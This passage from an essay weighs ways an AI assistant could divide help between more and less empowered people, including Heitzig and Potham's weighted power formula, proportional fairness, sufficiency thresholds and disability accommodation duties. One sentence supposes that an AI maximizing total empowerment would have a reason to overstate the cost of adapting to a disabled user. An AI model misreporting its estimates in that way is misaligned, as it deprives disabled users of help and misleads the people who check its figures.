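Although Heitzig and Potham describe ξ as inequality aversion, their formula expresses priority in Parfit's sense, because each person's term depends only on that person's own power. It therefore avoids levelling down. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) compares giving one person 1 and another 10 with giving each of them 1. A strict egalitarian prefers the equal allocation, and a prioritarian prefers the unequal one. If the numbers are bits and ξ is 1, the formula also favors the unequal allocation, since P is almost 1 for it and 0 for the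 equal one.

In one respect the formula is stricter than Parfit's view. Once Ana has 10 bits, her term can fall by only about 0.001 more, however much more power she gains. Giving Ben, who has no bits, just 0.0014 bits would lower his term by the same amount. This limit prevents any one person from becoming an empowerment monster, but it also means that a vast gain to Ana counts for no more than a barely noticeable gain to Ben.

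The formula also has to specify the period over which people's power is compared. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off at the moment from people who are worse off over their whole lives. Suppose the programmer breaks both wrists and for a month has less power than the man with the switch, who still has less over his lifetime. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power at each moment before combining moments, so the programmer would get more weight for that month. They also describe an alternative that first calculates each person's power over a lifetime, which would favor the man. They chose the first order mainly for practical reasons, such as being able to use P as a reward when training an AI.

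Heitzig and Potham's treatment of uncertainty bears on Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection. Suppose an assistant has one user, who is equally likely to end up with 1 bit or 10. It can prepare something that will add 1 bit in the bad case or something that will add 3 in the good one. Preparing for the good case adds more bits on average, 1.5 rather than 0.5, but an assistant following the full objective with all its parameters set to 1 would prepare for the bad case. Heitzig and Potham chose this caution because they want the AI to reduce uncertainty. Their axioms also permit a plain average over possible outcomes, which a designer who agreed with Otsuka and Voorhoeve could use instead. The assistant would then prepare for the good case, and an AI dividing help between two people would still favor the less empowered one.

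### The equal split and its assumption

The AI in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper generally splits resources equally between two people who gain equally from them. If each person gets f(m) bits from m units, the AI may favor one of them only if 2^(−ξ f(m)) is not convex, which happens when yields rise so steeply that an additional unit reduces a person's powerlessness by more than the previous unit did. Heitzig and Potham add that a larger ξ makes the split more equal.

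How much more the second unit of help must add than the first before the AI gives both to one person depends on the size of the gains. Suppose two people start with zero bits, the AI has two units to give, and ξ is 1. If a first unit adds one bit, giving each person one unit reduces the sum of their terms from 2 to 1. Giving both units to one person always leaves the sum above 1, however much the second unit adds, because the other person's term is still 1. But if a first unit adds only 0.1 bits, the AI should give both units to the same person as soon as the second adds more than about 0.11. When gains are this small, nobody's weight changes much, so the AI behaves almost as if it were maximizing the total number of bits.

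The result uses the same f for both people, so it assumes that Ana and Ben convert help into power equally well, which is often false. Kuppler and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption in their review of principles for automated allocation, setting aside differences in how well people turn resources into well-being. Those differences are the main problem for someone who needs special equipment or translated software.

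### When people convert help at different rates

Heitzig and Potham don't work out what their AI would do if yields differed, but the answer follows from their formula. Suppose Ana gains a₁ bits from every unit and Ben gains a smaller amount, a₂. One more unit for either person reduces the sum of terms in proportion to that person's yield multiplied by their term. If both get help, the best division makes these products equal:

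a₁ 2^(−ξ I₁) = a₂ 2^(−ξ I₂)

Taking logarithms gives

I₁ − I₂ = log₂(a₁/a₂) / ξ

Whenever both people get help, Ana ends up ahead by a number of bits that depends on the ratio of their yields and on ξ, but not on the size of the budget. If their yields are 1 and 0.25 and ξ is 1, she ends up 2 bits ahead. Raising ξ shrinks her lead toward zero, which is what maximin would produce. When ξ is close to zero, the lead is so large that any ordinary budget goes entirely to Ana, as under the sum objective.

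If Ana and Ben start with equal power, their weights are equal, so the AI helps Ana first because she gains more from each unit. The first 2 units of a 10-unit budget put her 2 bits ahead. The AI then increases their power at the same rate. Each further bit takes 1 unit for Ana and 4 for Ben, so she gets 1.6 of the remaining 8 units and he gets 6.4.

Engineers use another compromise, called proportional fairness. In *Selective Fair Scheduling over Fading Channels*, Destounis, Paschos and Gesbert (2018) define a division as proportionally fair if, under a switch to any other division, the percentage changes in what people get would add up to zero or less. When people start from zero and have constant yields, this means giving them equal amounts of help. Moving one of Ben's 5 units to Ana would raise her power by 20% and reduce his by 20%, so the changes would add up to zero.

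| Rule | Units for Ana | Units for Ben | Ana's bits | Ben's bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum objective | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Proportional fairness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Heitzig and Potham, ξ = 1 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Maximin | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Setting ξ at 1 therefore gives Ben a real choice but reduces total empowerment by almost half. The loss looks even larger when counted in options. Ana could have chosen among 1,024 outcomes and now has about 12, while Ben goes from 1 to about 3. Someone who accepts the Priority View could reasonably find this worthwhile or excessive, because the view doesn't specify how much extra weight the worse off should get.

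How fair a rule looks also depends on what it counts. Proportional fairness maximizes the sum of the logarithms of what people get. Bits are already the logarithm of the number of options, so the sum objective, which gives Ben nothing here, is proportional fairness applied to options. On the scale that Destounis and colleagues describe, 0 means maximizing the total, 1 means proportional fairness, and higher numbers approach maximin. Applied to options, a ξ of 1 corresponds to 2 on that scale.

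Unequal starting points can reverse the order in which people get help. Ben goes first if ξ multiplied by Ana's existing lead in bits is greater than log₂(a₁/a₂). The programmer has an 8-bit lead over the man with the switch, and she gains five times as much from an hour of help. If ξ is 1, the AI would give him all ten hours, because 8 is greater than log₂ 5, which is about 2.3. He would gain 2 bits from those hours, whereas she would have gained 10. She would get the first hour only if her yield were more than 256 times his.

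### The bottomless pit

If helping Ben does almost nothing, a rule that gives him priority can use up nearly all the resources and leave him about as powerless as before. Critics of maximin call this the bottomless-pit objection. Suppose his yield drops to 0.01 bits per unit, while Ana's stays at 1. Maximin then gives him 9.9 of the 10 units, which leaves each of them with about 0.1 bits. Ben gets about 7% more options than he would have with no help, but Ana loses nearly all of the 10 bits she could have had.

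With ξ at 1, the AI spends about 3.3 units on Ben. This raises his power by 0.03 bits, giving him about 2% more options, while Ana gets 6.7 bits instead of 10. Because Ben gets less than half of the help, Heitzig and Potham's formula can violate Sen's Weak Equity Axiom. Proportional fairness would give him 5 units, which is more than their formula gives him when his yield is a hundredth of Ana's, but less than it gives him when his yield is a quarter of hers. If his yield fell below about a thousandth of Ana's, their formula would give him nothing from a budget of this size.

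A larger budget makes the problem worse. Once Ana is about 6.6 bits ahead, 99 of every 100 further units go to Ben, because he needs a hundred times as many as she does to gain the same power. With a budget of 100 units, Ben gets 92 and gains 0.9 bits, while Ana ends up with 7.6 bits instead of the 100 she would have if she got every unit. In a rich society, then, an AI with ξ at 1 would treat the two of them much as maximin does.

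Wireless networks have a similar problem. Destounis and colleagues simulated a base station with ten ordinary users, then added users whose average data rate was a hundred times lower. Under proportional fairness, adding one weak user reduced the total data rate by almost 10%, and adding ten reduced it by 40%. They call the lost share of the maximum the "price of fairness". They propose being fair to most users and temporarily refusing service to the rest, while guaranteeing that subscribers get through most of the times they try. This makes sense for someone who is in a tunnel today and will have a good signal tomorrow, but it would be hard to justify to a person whose yield is low every day.

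The objection is strongest if Ben's yield can't change. Suppose instead that it is low only because software barely responds to his switch, and that a repair would raise it to 1. An AI with ξ at 1 would spend up to about 8 of its 10 units on the repair and split the rest equally. At that limit, Ana and Ben would each have about 1 bit. An AI that maximized the sum would spend nothing on the repair. Extra weight on the least empowered can therefore give an AI a reason to remove the barrier that makes someone hard to help. Even so, spending 8 units to leave each of them with 1 bit seems excessive when Ana could have had 10, and some impairments have no known repair.

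Supporters of the Priority View can accept the objection to maximin without giving up priority. They need a weight that lets a large gain for Ana outweigh a tiny one for Ben, and lowering ξ is one way to get it. With ξ at 0.5, an AI with 10 units would give Ben nothing if his yield were 0.01, but would still give him 4.8 units if his yield were 0.25.

### Protecting a person's last bit

Heitzig and Potham favor a ξ of at least 1 because they don't want an AI to take away a person's last choice between two things in order to make someone else more powerful. With ξ at 1, two people who have 1 bit each contribute ½ + ½ = 1 to the sum of terms. If one of them falls to zero bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum rises above 1 and P falls, however much power the other gains.

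Heitzig and Potham generalize this in their 2026 paper. Reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 can't be made up for by raising k other people from 1 bit to any level, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

At ξ = 1, the guarantee covers one other person. It fails with two, because the AI would accept the loss if both rose above 2 bits. A ξ of 2 covers three other people, and a ξ of 10 covers 1,023. ξ would have to be about 33 to cover 8 billion.

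Such a high ξ brings back the bottomless pit problem. If Ben's yield is 0.01, an AI with ξ at 33 gives him 9.7 of its 10 units, almost as many as maximin would. Such a high ξ would also magnify any error in measured power. Overstating Ben's power by 0.1 bits would cut the weight of helping him to about a tenth of what it should be.

A ξ of 33 is necessary only if everyone else also has a single bit, because gains count for less when they go to people who already have more. The formula implies that with ξ at 1, Ben's last bit is safe against gains to as many as 512 people who have 10 bits each, or to more than 8 billion people who have 34 bits each. An AI with a modest ξ would thus protect a nearly powerless person from a powerful majority, but not from a large number of people who are nearly powerless themselves.

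The guarantee covers only the loss of a whole bit. If Ana and Ben have 1 bit each, an AI with ξ at 1 would reduce Ben to half a bit if doing so raised Ana above about 1.8 bits. It wouldn't take Ben's other half bit, however much Ana gained, because the result would be worse than where they both started.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that Ben gets a first bit. Suppose he and a thousand people like Ana all start from zero, his yield is 0.25, and the AI has 1,000 units. With ξ at 1, each of the thousand must have 2 bits before Ben's first unit is worth as much as one of theirs, so the AI gives each of them 1 unit and Ben nothing. With 4 of those units, Ben would have had a whole bit, and each of the others would have had only 0.004 bits less. A standard criticism of prioritarianism, listed by Kuppler and colleagues, is that it can let small benefits to many better-off people outweigh a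 large benefit to one person who is badly off. Here the others start no better off than Ben, but the AI still empowers them first.

### Who should choose the weight

A company that builds an assistant could set ξ on its own, and might prefer a low value if its paying customers are mostly programmers. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish an AI that serves its operator's goals from one that considers everyone it affects. An AI with ξ near zero might suit its operator and still fail Ben. Korinek and Balwit discuss maximizing the sum of everyone's utility and maximizing the utility of the worst-off person as possible goals for AI, and ξ ranges between much the same extremes.

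They also warn against leaving the decision to a well-meaning developer. Someone who sincerely tries to carry out society's wishes but misjudges them becomes a dictator if no democratic process can correct the mistake. This is a serious risk with ξ because few of the people ξ affects would know it exists or how changing it from 1 to 2 would affect them.

Citizens could judge examples more easily than a value of ξ. Heitzig and Potham calculate that when ξ is 1, taking one option from a person who has many can be offset by giving two to someone with the same number, or five to someone with twice as many. Under the formula, the break-even point for the person with twice as many is about 2 options if ξ is 0, 4 if it is 1 and 8 if it is 2. A public body could ask people which exchanges they would accept and infer ξ from their answers. The answers might vary with the kind of option, which would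 suggest that no single value of ξ suits every kind of help.

People would also disagree with one another. Korinek and Balwit point out that no voting method can reliably combine everyone's preferences into one consistent ranking, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. They suggest that an AI should at least follow the rankings that nearly everyone agrees on. Suppose almost everyone wants ξ to be between 0.5 and 2. If Ben's yield is 0.25, he should get between 4.8 and 7.2 of the 10 units. The AI could safely give him 4.8 and Ana 2.8, leaving only 2.4 units in dispute. If his yield is 0.01, the same range would give him anything from nothing to 6.6 units, so most of the units would still be in dispute.

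Korinek and Balwit note that societies often deal with such disagreements through rights, which secure certain things for everyone and leave the rest open. Heitzig and Potham likewise appeal to minimal individual rights to defend their strong protection of the last bit. But in their formula that protection follows from the value of ξ, so a society that wanted to guarantee everyone a basic level of control would also have to accept the effect of that value on every other division of help.

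## Minimum levels, equal shares and duties to accommodate

A society could guarantee everyone a basic level of control more directly by giving the AI a minimum that each person should reach. It could also require the AI to give everyone the same amount of help, adapt its help to disabled people, or change surroundings that many people share. These remedies still involve choosing whom to help when resources are scarce, even though they don't weight one person's bits against another's.

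### A minimum that everyone should reach

In *Creating Capabilities*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2011) argues that a just society would bring every citizen above a minimum level in ten capabilities, including life, bodily health, play, ties to other people, planning one's own life, and control over one's political and material surroundings. She holds that greater natural talent doesn't entitle anyone to better treatment, and that people who need more help to reach the minimum should get more. Under the sum objective, by contrast, the man with the switch gets less.

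A minimum number of bits would be a poor substitute for Nussbaum's list of capabilities. She holds that more of one capability can't make up for the lack of another, so someone with 50 bits of control over a computer but no way to leave the house would still be below her minimum. Her list also leaves out abilities that hardly matter, such as whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head, which a count of bits would include.

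The philosopher Harry Frankfurt also defends minimum levels, arguing that people should have enough rather than the same. *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?* discusses a case in which ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, but there are only forty units. Equal shares give everyone four units, so all ten die, whereas giving five units each to eight people saves them.

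When people need different amounts of help to reach a minimum level, lifting as many as possible to that level favors those who need the least. Suppose three people need 2, 4 and 20 units of help, and the AI has 6. If it lifts as many people as possible, it helps the first two and gives the third nothing, much as Chicago's schools neglected pupils who were far from the pass mark. If it gives all 6 units to the third, that person gets less than a third of the way and nobody reaches the minimum.

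Stein (2009), in *Nussbaum*, gives a similar example about length of life. Without treatment, one patient will die 40 years short of a normal lifespan, a second 50 years short, and two others 2 years short. Doctors can give the first patient 20 more years, the second 5, or the last two 2 each. To maximize total years gained, they would treat the first patient. To help the worst-off, they would treat the second, and to maximize the number of people who reach a normal lifespan, they would treat the last two. Stein objects that Nussbaum's theory doesn't determine which to choose. An AI's developers would have to give it a rule for such cases.

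Nussbaum calls these choices tragic because every option wrongs someone, and she wants societies to find ways to avoid them in the future. For example, some poor parents in India kept their children out of school because the family needed the children's wages. The state of Kerala responded with flexible school hours and a midday meal that more than made up for the lost wages. But an AI still has to decide what to do with today's 6 units. In the meantime, Nussbaum advises moving people closer to the minimum even if they can't yet reach it, for instance by giving every child primary schooling before secondary schooling is possible for all.

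Stein, a utilitarian, argues that Nussbaum's policy choices implicitly aim for the greatest benefit. Nussbaum supports expensive special education in rich countries but calls for universal primary education in poor ones, where the salary of one disabled child's assistant might instead pay a teacher for thirty other children. This is weaker evidence than Stein suggests, since hiring the teacher would also be the right choice under a rule of bringing as many children as possible up to the minimum.

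### How firm the minimum should be

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, rejects the priority view, on which the weight of a benefit falls steadily as people become better off, partly because it can favor small benefits for many people who are doing well. In one of his examples, 10 people in a very bad condition could each gain 50 units of well-being, or 15,000 flourishing people could each gain 1 unit from some excellent chocolates. The priority view can favor giving out the chocolates because so many people would get them. Crisp would instead give absolute priority to any nontrivial benefit for people below a threshold, with benefits mattering more the worse off those people are. Among people above the threshold, nobody has priority.

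A threshold would sometimes help Ben. In the earlier example with a thousand people like Ana, he got nothing under Heitzig and Potham's formula until the budget exceeded 2,000 units. With an absolute minimum of 1 bit, he would reach that level once the budget was 1,004 units, with 1 unit for each of the others and 4 for him. But if there were only 1,000 units and the AI wanted to bring as many people as possible up to the minimum, he would still get nothing.

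Giving absolute priority to people below a threshold can mean forgoing large gains for people just above it. Crisp considers a threshold of 25, where raising one person from 22 to 24 takes precedence over raising any number of people from 26 to 100. He accepts this because he thinks an impartial observer would feel compassion, as distinct from general goodwill, only for people below the threshold. *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a view on which a person's extra weight shrinks smoothly to zero as they approach the threshold. This would suit an AI better because its measurements are uncertain. With a sharp threshold, overestimating Ben's power by 0.1 bits could remove all of his priority.

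Conflicts remain among people below the threshold. Crisp imagines that we can either release one person from a torture chamber or cure the migraines of several thousand people who are just below the threshold. He replies that his principle allows the size of a benefit enough weight to favor the torture victim. That is true, but somebody would have to choose that weight, which is much the same task as choosing ξ.

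Some people can't reach the minimum. Stein points out that even the richest countries have citizens who will not live a normal lifespan no matter how much anyone spends, although more spending might always help them slightly. Giving these citizens absolute priority would also require spending without limit.

One response is to lower the minimum for some people. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) lets it depend on a person's characteristics, because a profound disability may put some levels out of reach. In a passage that Stein quotes, Nussbaum rejects this approach because it would let societies avoid goals that are merely difficult and expensive. Her worry applies even more to an AI that underestimates people. If it wrongly concluded that Ben could never handle more than two options, it might lower his minimum to 1 bit and then treat him as fully served. A safer design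 would keep the same minimum for everyone and limit the resources the AI uses to try to reach it.

### Which options count as a benefit

London and Heidari also use minimum levels to separate trivial benefits from meaningful ones. In their model, an AI provides a weak benefit if it only lets someone do something new that they like, such as playing music by voice without reaching for a phone. It provides a meaningful benefit, which they also call assistance, if it improves the person's access to basic capabilities or their ability to pursue a considered life plan. An AI that counts bits doesn't make this distinction, so it could spend hours giving Ana more ways to play music.

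They also set two conditions for an AI to treat someone permissibly. It must not leave a person who could live above the minimum unable to do so, and it must not take away the best lives open to that person without leaving something at least as good by the person's own values. For people already below the minimum, they add that the AI must at least not worsen their access to basic capabilities. These conditions protect Ben more from losses than from neglect. The definitions of assistance also apply to one person at a time, so they don't determine whom to help first.

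Heitzig and Potham object that such an account requires an AI to understand deeply what things mean to people, and that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. This is a real difficulty, and Nussbaum herself treats her list as a proposal open to challenge and leaves the exact levels to each nation. *Nussbaum's political liberalism* reports that every nation currently falls short of her standard.

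Heitzig and Potham's measure also needs a list, of the goals people might have, and giving all of those goals equal importance is itself a judgment about what matters. Nussbaum at least defends her judgments openly, so that people can dispute them. London and Heidari offer their model to help specialists in AI and ethics talk to one another, and do not currently intend developers to automate their criteria.

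Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI could also pursue some other aim while keeping long-term human power from falling, though they warn this may be impossible. The limit would apply to their combined measure for the whole population, so the AI could still let Ben lose some power if others gained enough. Protecting him would take a separate limit for each person.

### The same help for everyone

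An AI that gives everyone equal help doesn't need to estimate yields, so it can't neglect Ben by misjudging his yield. Outsiders can also easily check whether it followed the rule. But people with low yields still end up with less control.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a result is unjust. Lundgard describes a long debate between capability theorists, such as Sen and Nussbaum, and philosophers such as John Rawls and Thomas Pogge, who would measure justice by the resources people hold. Rawls counts rights and opportunities as resources, as well as money.

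Pogge set out his defense of resources in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002). He agrees that institutions shouldn't cater only to typical people, but denies that justice requires extra resources to make up for natural differences. He argues that to award such compensation, a society would have to judge some people's natural endowments worse overall than others', and that this is demeaning. Equal shares let it treat people as different without ranking them. He also doubts that capability theorists can offer a public standard precise enough to apply.

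An AI that estimated everyone's yield would actually produce the ranking Pogge fears, and Ben would score low. Capability theorists can answer that Ben's larger claim need not imply that he is inferior. On their view, everyone is entitled to take part in society as an equal, and this takes more resources for some people because others designed their surroundings without them in mind. According to Lundgard, they also argue that resource measures are biased against disabled people, and that adding more kinds of resources to the list does not remove the bias. Their answer works best if the AI looks for barriers, such as software that doesn't respond to switches, rather than giving each person a score.

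Someone who favors equal resources could partly agree with the capability theorists. Developers may have spent thousands of hours making a program work well with a keyboard and none making it work with a switch. If those hours count as part of Ana's share, an equal division would now give much more to Ben. The two sides might then recommend similar policies, although someone would have to decide how much past design work to count toward each user's share.

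Equality may also matter more for some kinds of help than for others. Nussbaum argues that giving women half as many votes as men would insult them, however much influence half a vote carried, but that decent housing for all may be enough even if some people have better homes. By the same reasoning, an assistant that helps people petition officials may have to serve everyone equally well, but one that helps them edit vacation videos may not.

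### Adapting help up to a cost limit

The law often requires institutions to adapt what they offer to a particular person. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, defines reasonable accommodation as necessary changes that do not impose a disproportionate or undue burden, and it classes refusing them as discrimination. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 similarly requires employers to accommodate qualified disabled workers unless this would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense given factors such as the employer's size and resources.

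These duties do not depend on whether somebody else would gain more from the money. The size of the benefit can still matter, since an American appeals court held in *Vande Zande v. Wisconsin* (1995) that the cost of an accommodation must not be out of proportion to its benefit. But that test weighs the cost against the worker's own benefit, whereas an AI following the sum objective compares Ben's gain with Ana's.

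American law also gives disabled children a right to educational assistance, which Stein says can include an interpreter or assistant for a single child. Stein suspects this spending is justified even on utilitarian grounds in a rich country, because the money might not do more good elsewhere, but calls this an impressionistic judgment.

Suppose a company's assistant has 10,000 hours of help to give each month, and the company allows up to 100 hours for adapting it to any one person. If Ben's controller takes 60 hours to set up, he gets it, even if programmers would have gained more bits from those hours. But if 200 people each need 100 hours, they need twice as many hours as the assistant has. The company then needs a limit on the total hours for adaptations and a way to choose among the claims. Starting with the people who need the fewest hours would again favor those who are easy to help,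 but a lottery or a waiting list would not.

If the limit were a fraction of the computing budget for one conversation, almost any adaptation would seem excessive. The American test looks at the employer's resources more broadly, which suggests making the limit a fraction of the company's resources. An AI that maximizes the sum would also have a reason to overstate the resources an adaptation needs, because every hour it avoided spending on Ben could go to Ana. Somebody else should therefore set the limit and check the AI's estimates.

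An accommodation gives Ben access to the assistant but doesn't settle how much help he gets afterward. If he still gained half as much per hour as Ana, an AI maximizing the sum could set up his controller and then never help him again. Nussbaum endorses Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit's idea that people need capabilities they can count on in the future. For Ben, that might mean a guaranteed number of hours each month, which the AI couldn't move to someone else when the gains per hour changed.

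### One change for many people

Changing the surroundings is sometimes better than helping people one by one. Suppose a change takes 100 units of resources and gives 400 people 1 bit each. That is 4 bits per unit, but an AI that considered only the effect on a single user would count 0.01 bits per unit. If Ana gained 1 bit per unit from direct help, that AI would reject the change, even though using the same 100 units to help Ana would produce only 100 bits instead of 400.

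An AI that maximizes the sum would make the change without any special rule if it evaluated the 100 units together, had enough units available, and counted everyone who would benefit. If helping Ana yields 1 bit per unit, the change is worth making for any group of more than 100 people. For 80 people it would yield only 0.8 bits per unit, so the AI would help Ana instead.

The AI could easily undercount the people who would benefit. If the 400 people arrive at a rate of 40 a year and the AI plans only one year ahead, it calculates a yield of 0.4. It may also have no record of people who can't use the assistant yet. An assistant that works for one user at a time would have no reason to consider the others.

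More people may benefit than are disabled today. *Universalism Vulnerability and Egalitarianism* (Lowry 2018) describes a universalist view of disability, on which everyone has some impairment or can expect to have one during their life. This view strengthens the case for changes that help with common effects of aging, such as larger text. It gives little support for building an interface that only a few people will ever need, so individual accommodation remains important for them. The committee that oversees the UN convention makes a related distinction, treating accessibility as a duty to groups that applies in advance and accommodation as a duty to an individual who needs it.

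A high total also doesn't show who gained. Giving 4 people 100 bits each yields the same total as giving 400 people 1 bit each. Nussbaum accepts policies aimed at groups only as a means of improving individuals' capabilities, so an AI following her view would have to check what happened to each person. London and Heidari also hold that whether to give someone more resources, improve their abilities or change their surroundings is always an ethical question.

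### The four remedies on one example

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo start with no power and gain 1, 0.5 and 0.1 bits per unit of help. The minimum is 2 bits, so they need 2, 4 and 20 units to reach it, and the AI has 6 units to give. Repairing the software for Cleo's switch would take 3 units, which is within the limit for accommodations, and would raise her gain to 1 bit per unit. If ten groups like this one shared the repair, each would contribute 0.3 units.

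| Rule | Ana's bits | Ben's bits | Cleo's bits | Total bits | People at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum objective | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Minimum, lifting the most people | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Minimum, least empowered first | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Accommodation, then equal shares | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Shared repair, then equal shares | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 4.75 | 0 |

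Accommodating Cleo by herself takes half of Ana's and Ben's equal shares. When the groups share the repair, Ana and Ben lose very little and Cleo gains far more. An AI following the sum objective would reject even the shared repair, since Cleo would gain no more per unit than Ana. An AI that tries to bring the most people to the minimum would reject the unshared repair, because the remaining 3 units could bring only one person there.

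The last column makes the shared repair look worse than it is. Moving 0.2 units from Ben to the other two would bring both up to 2 bits. This would raise the number of people at the minimum from zero to two, although nobody's power would change by more than about 0.1 bits.

If no one could repair the software, Cleo would get nothing from a rule that lifts the most people to the minimum. Equal shares would give her 0.2 bits. Helping the least empowered first would give her 0.46 bits, but would use more than three-quarters of the budget on her and leave all three below the minimum.
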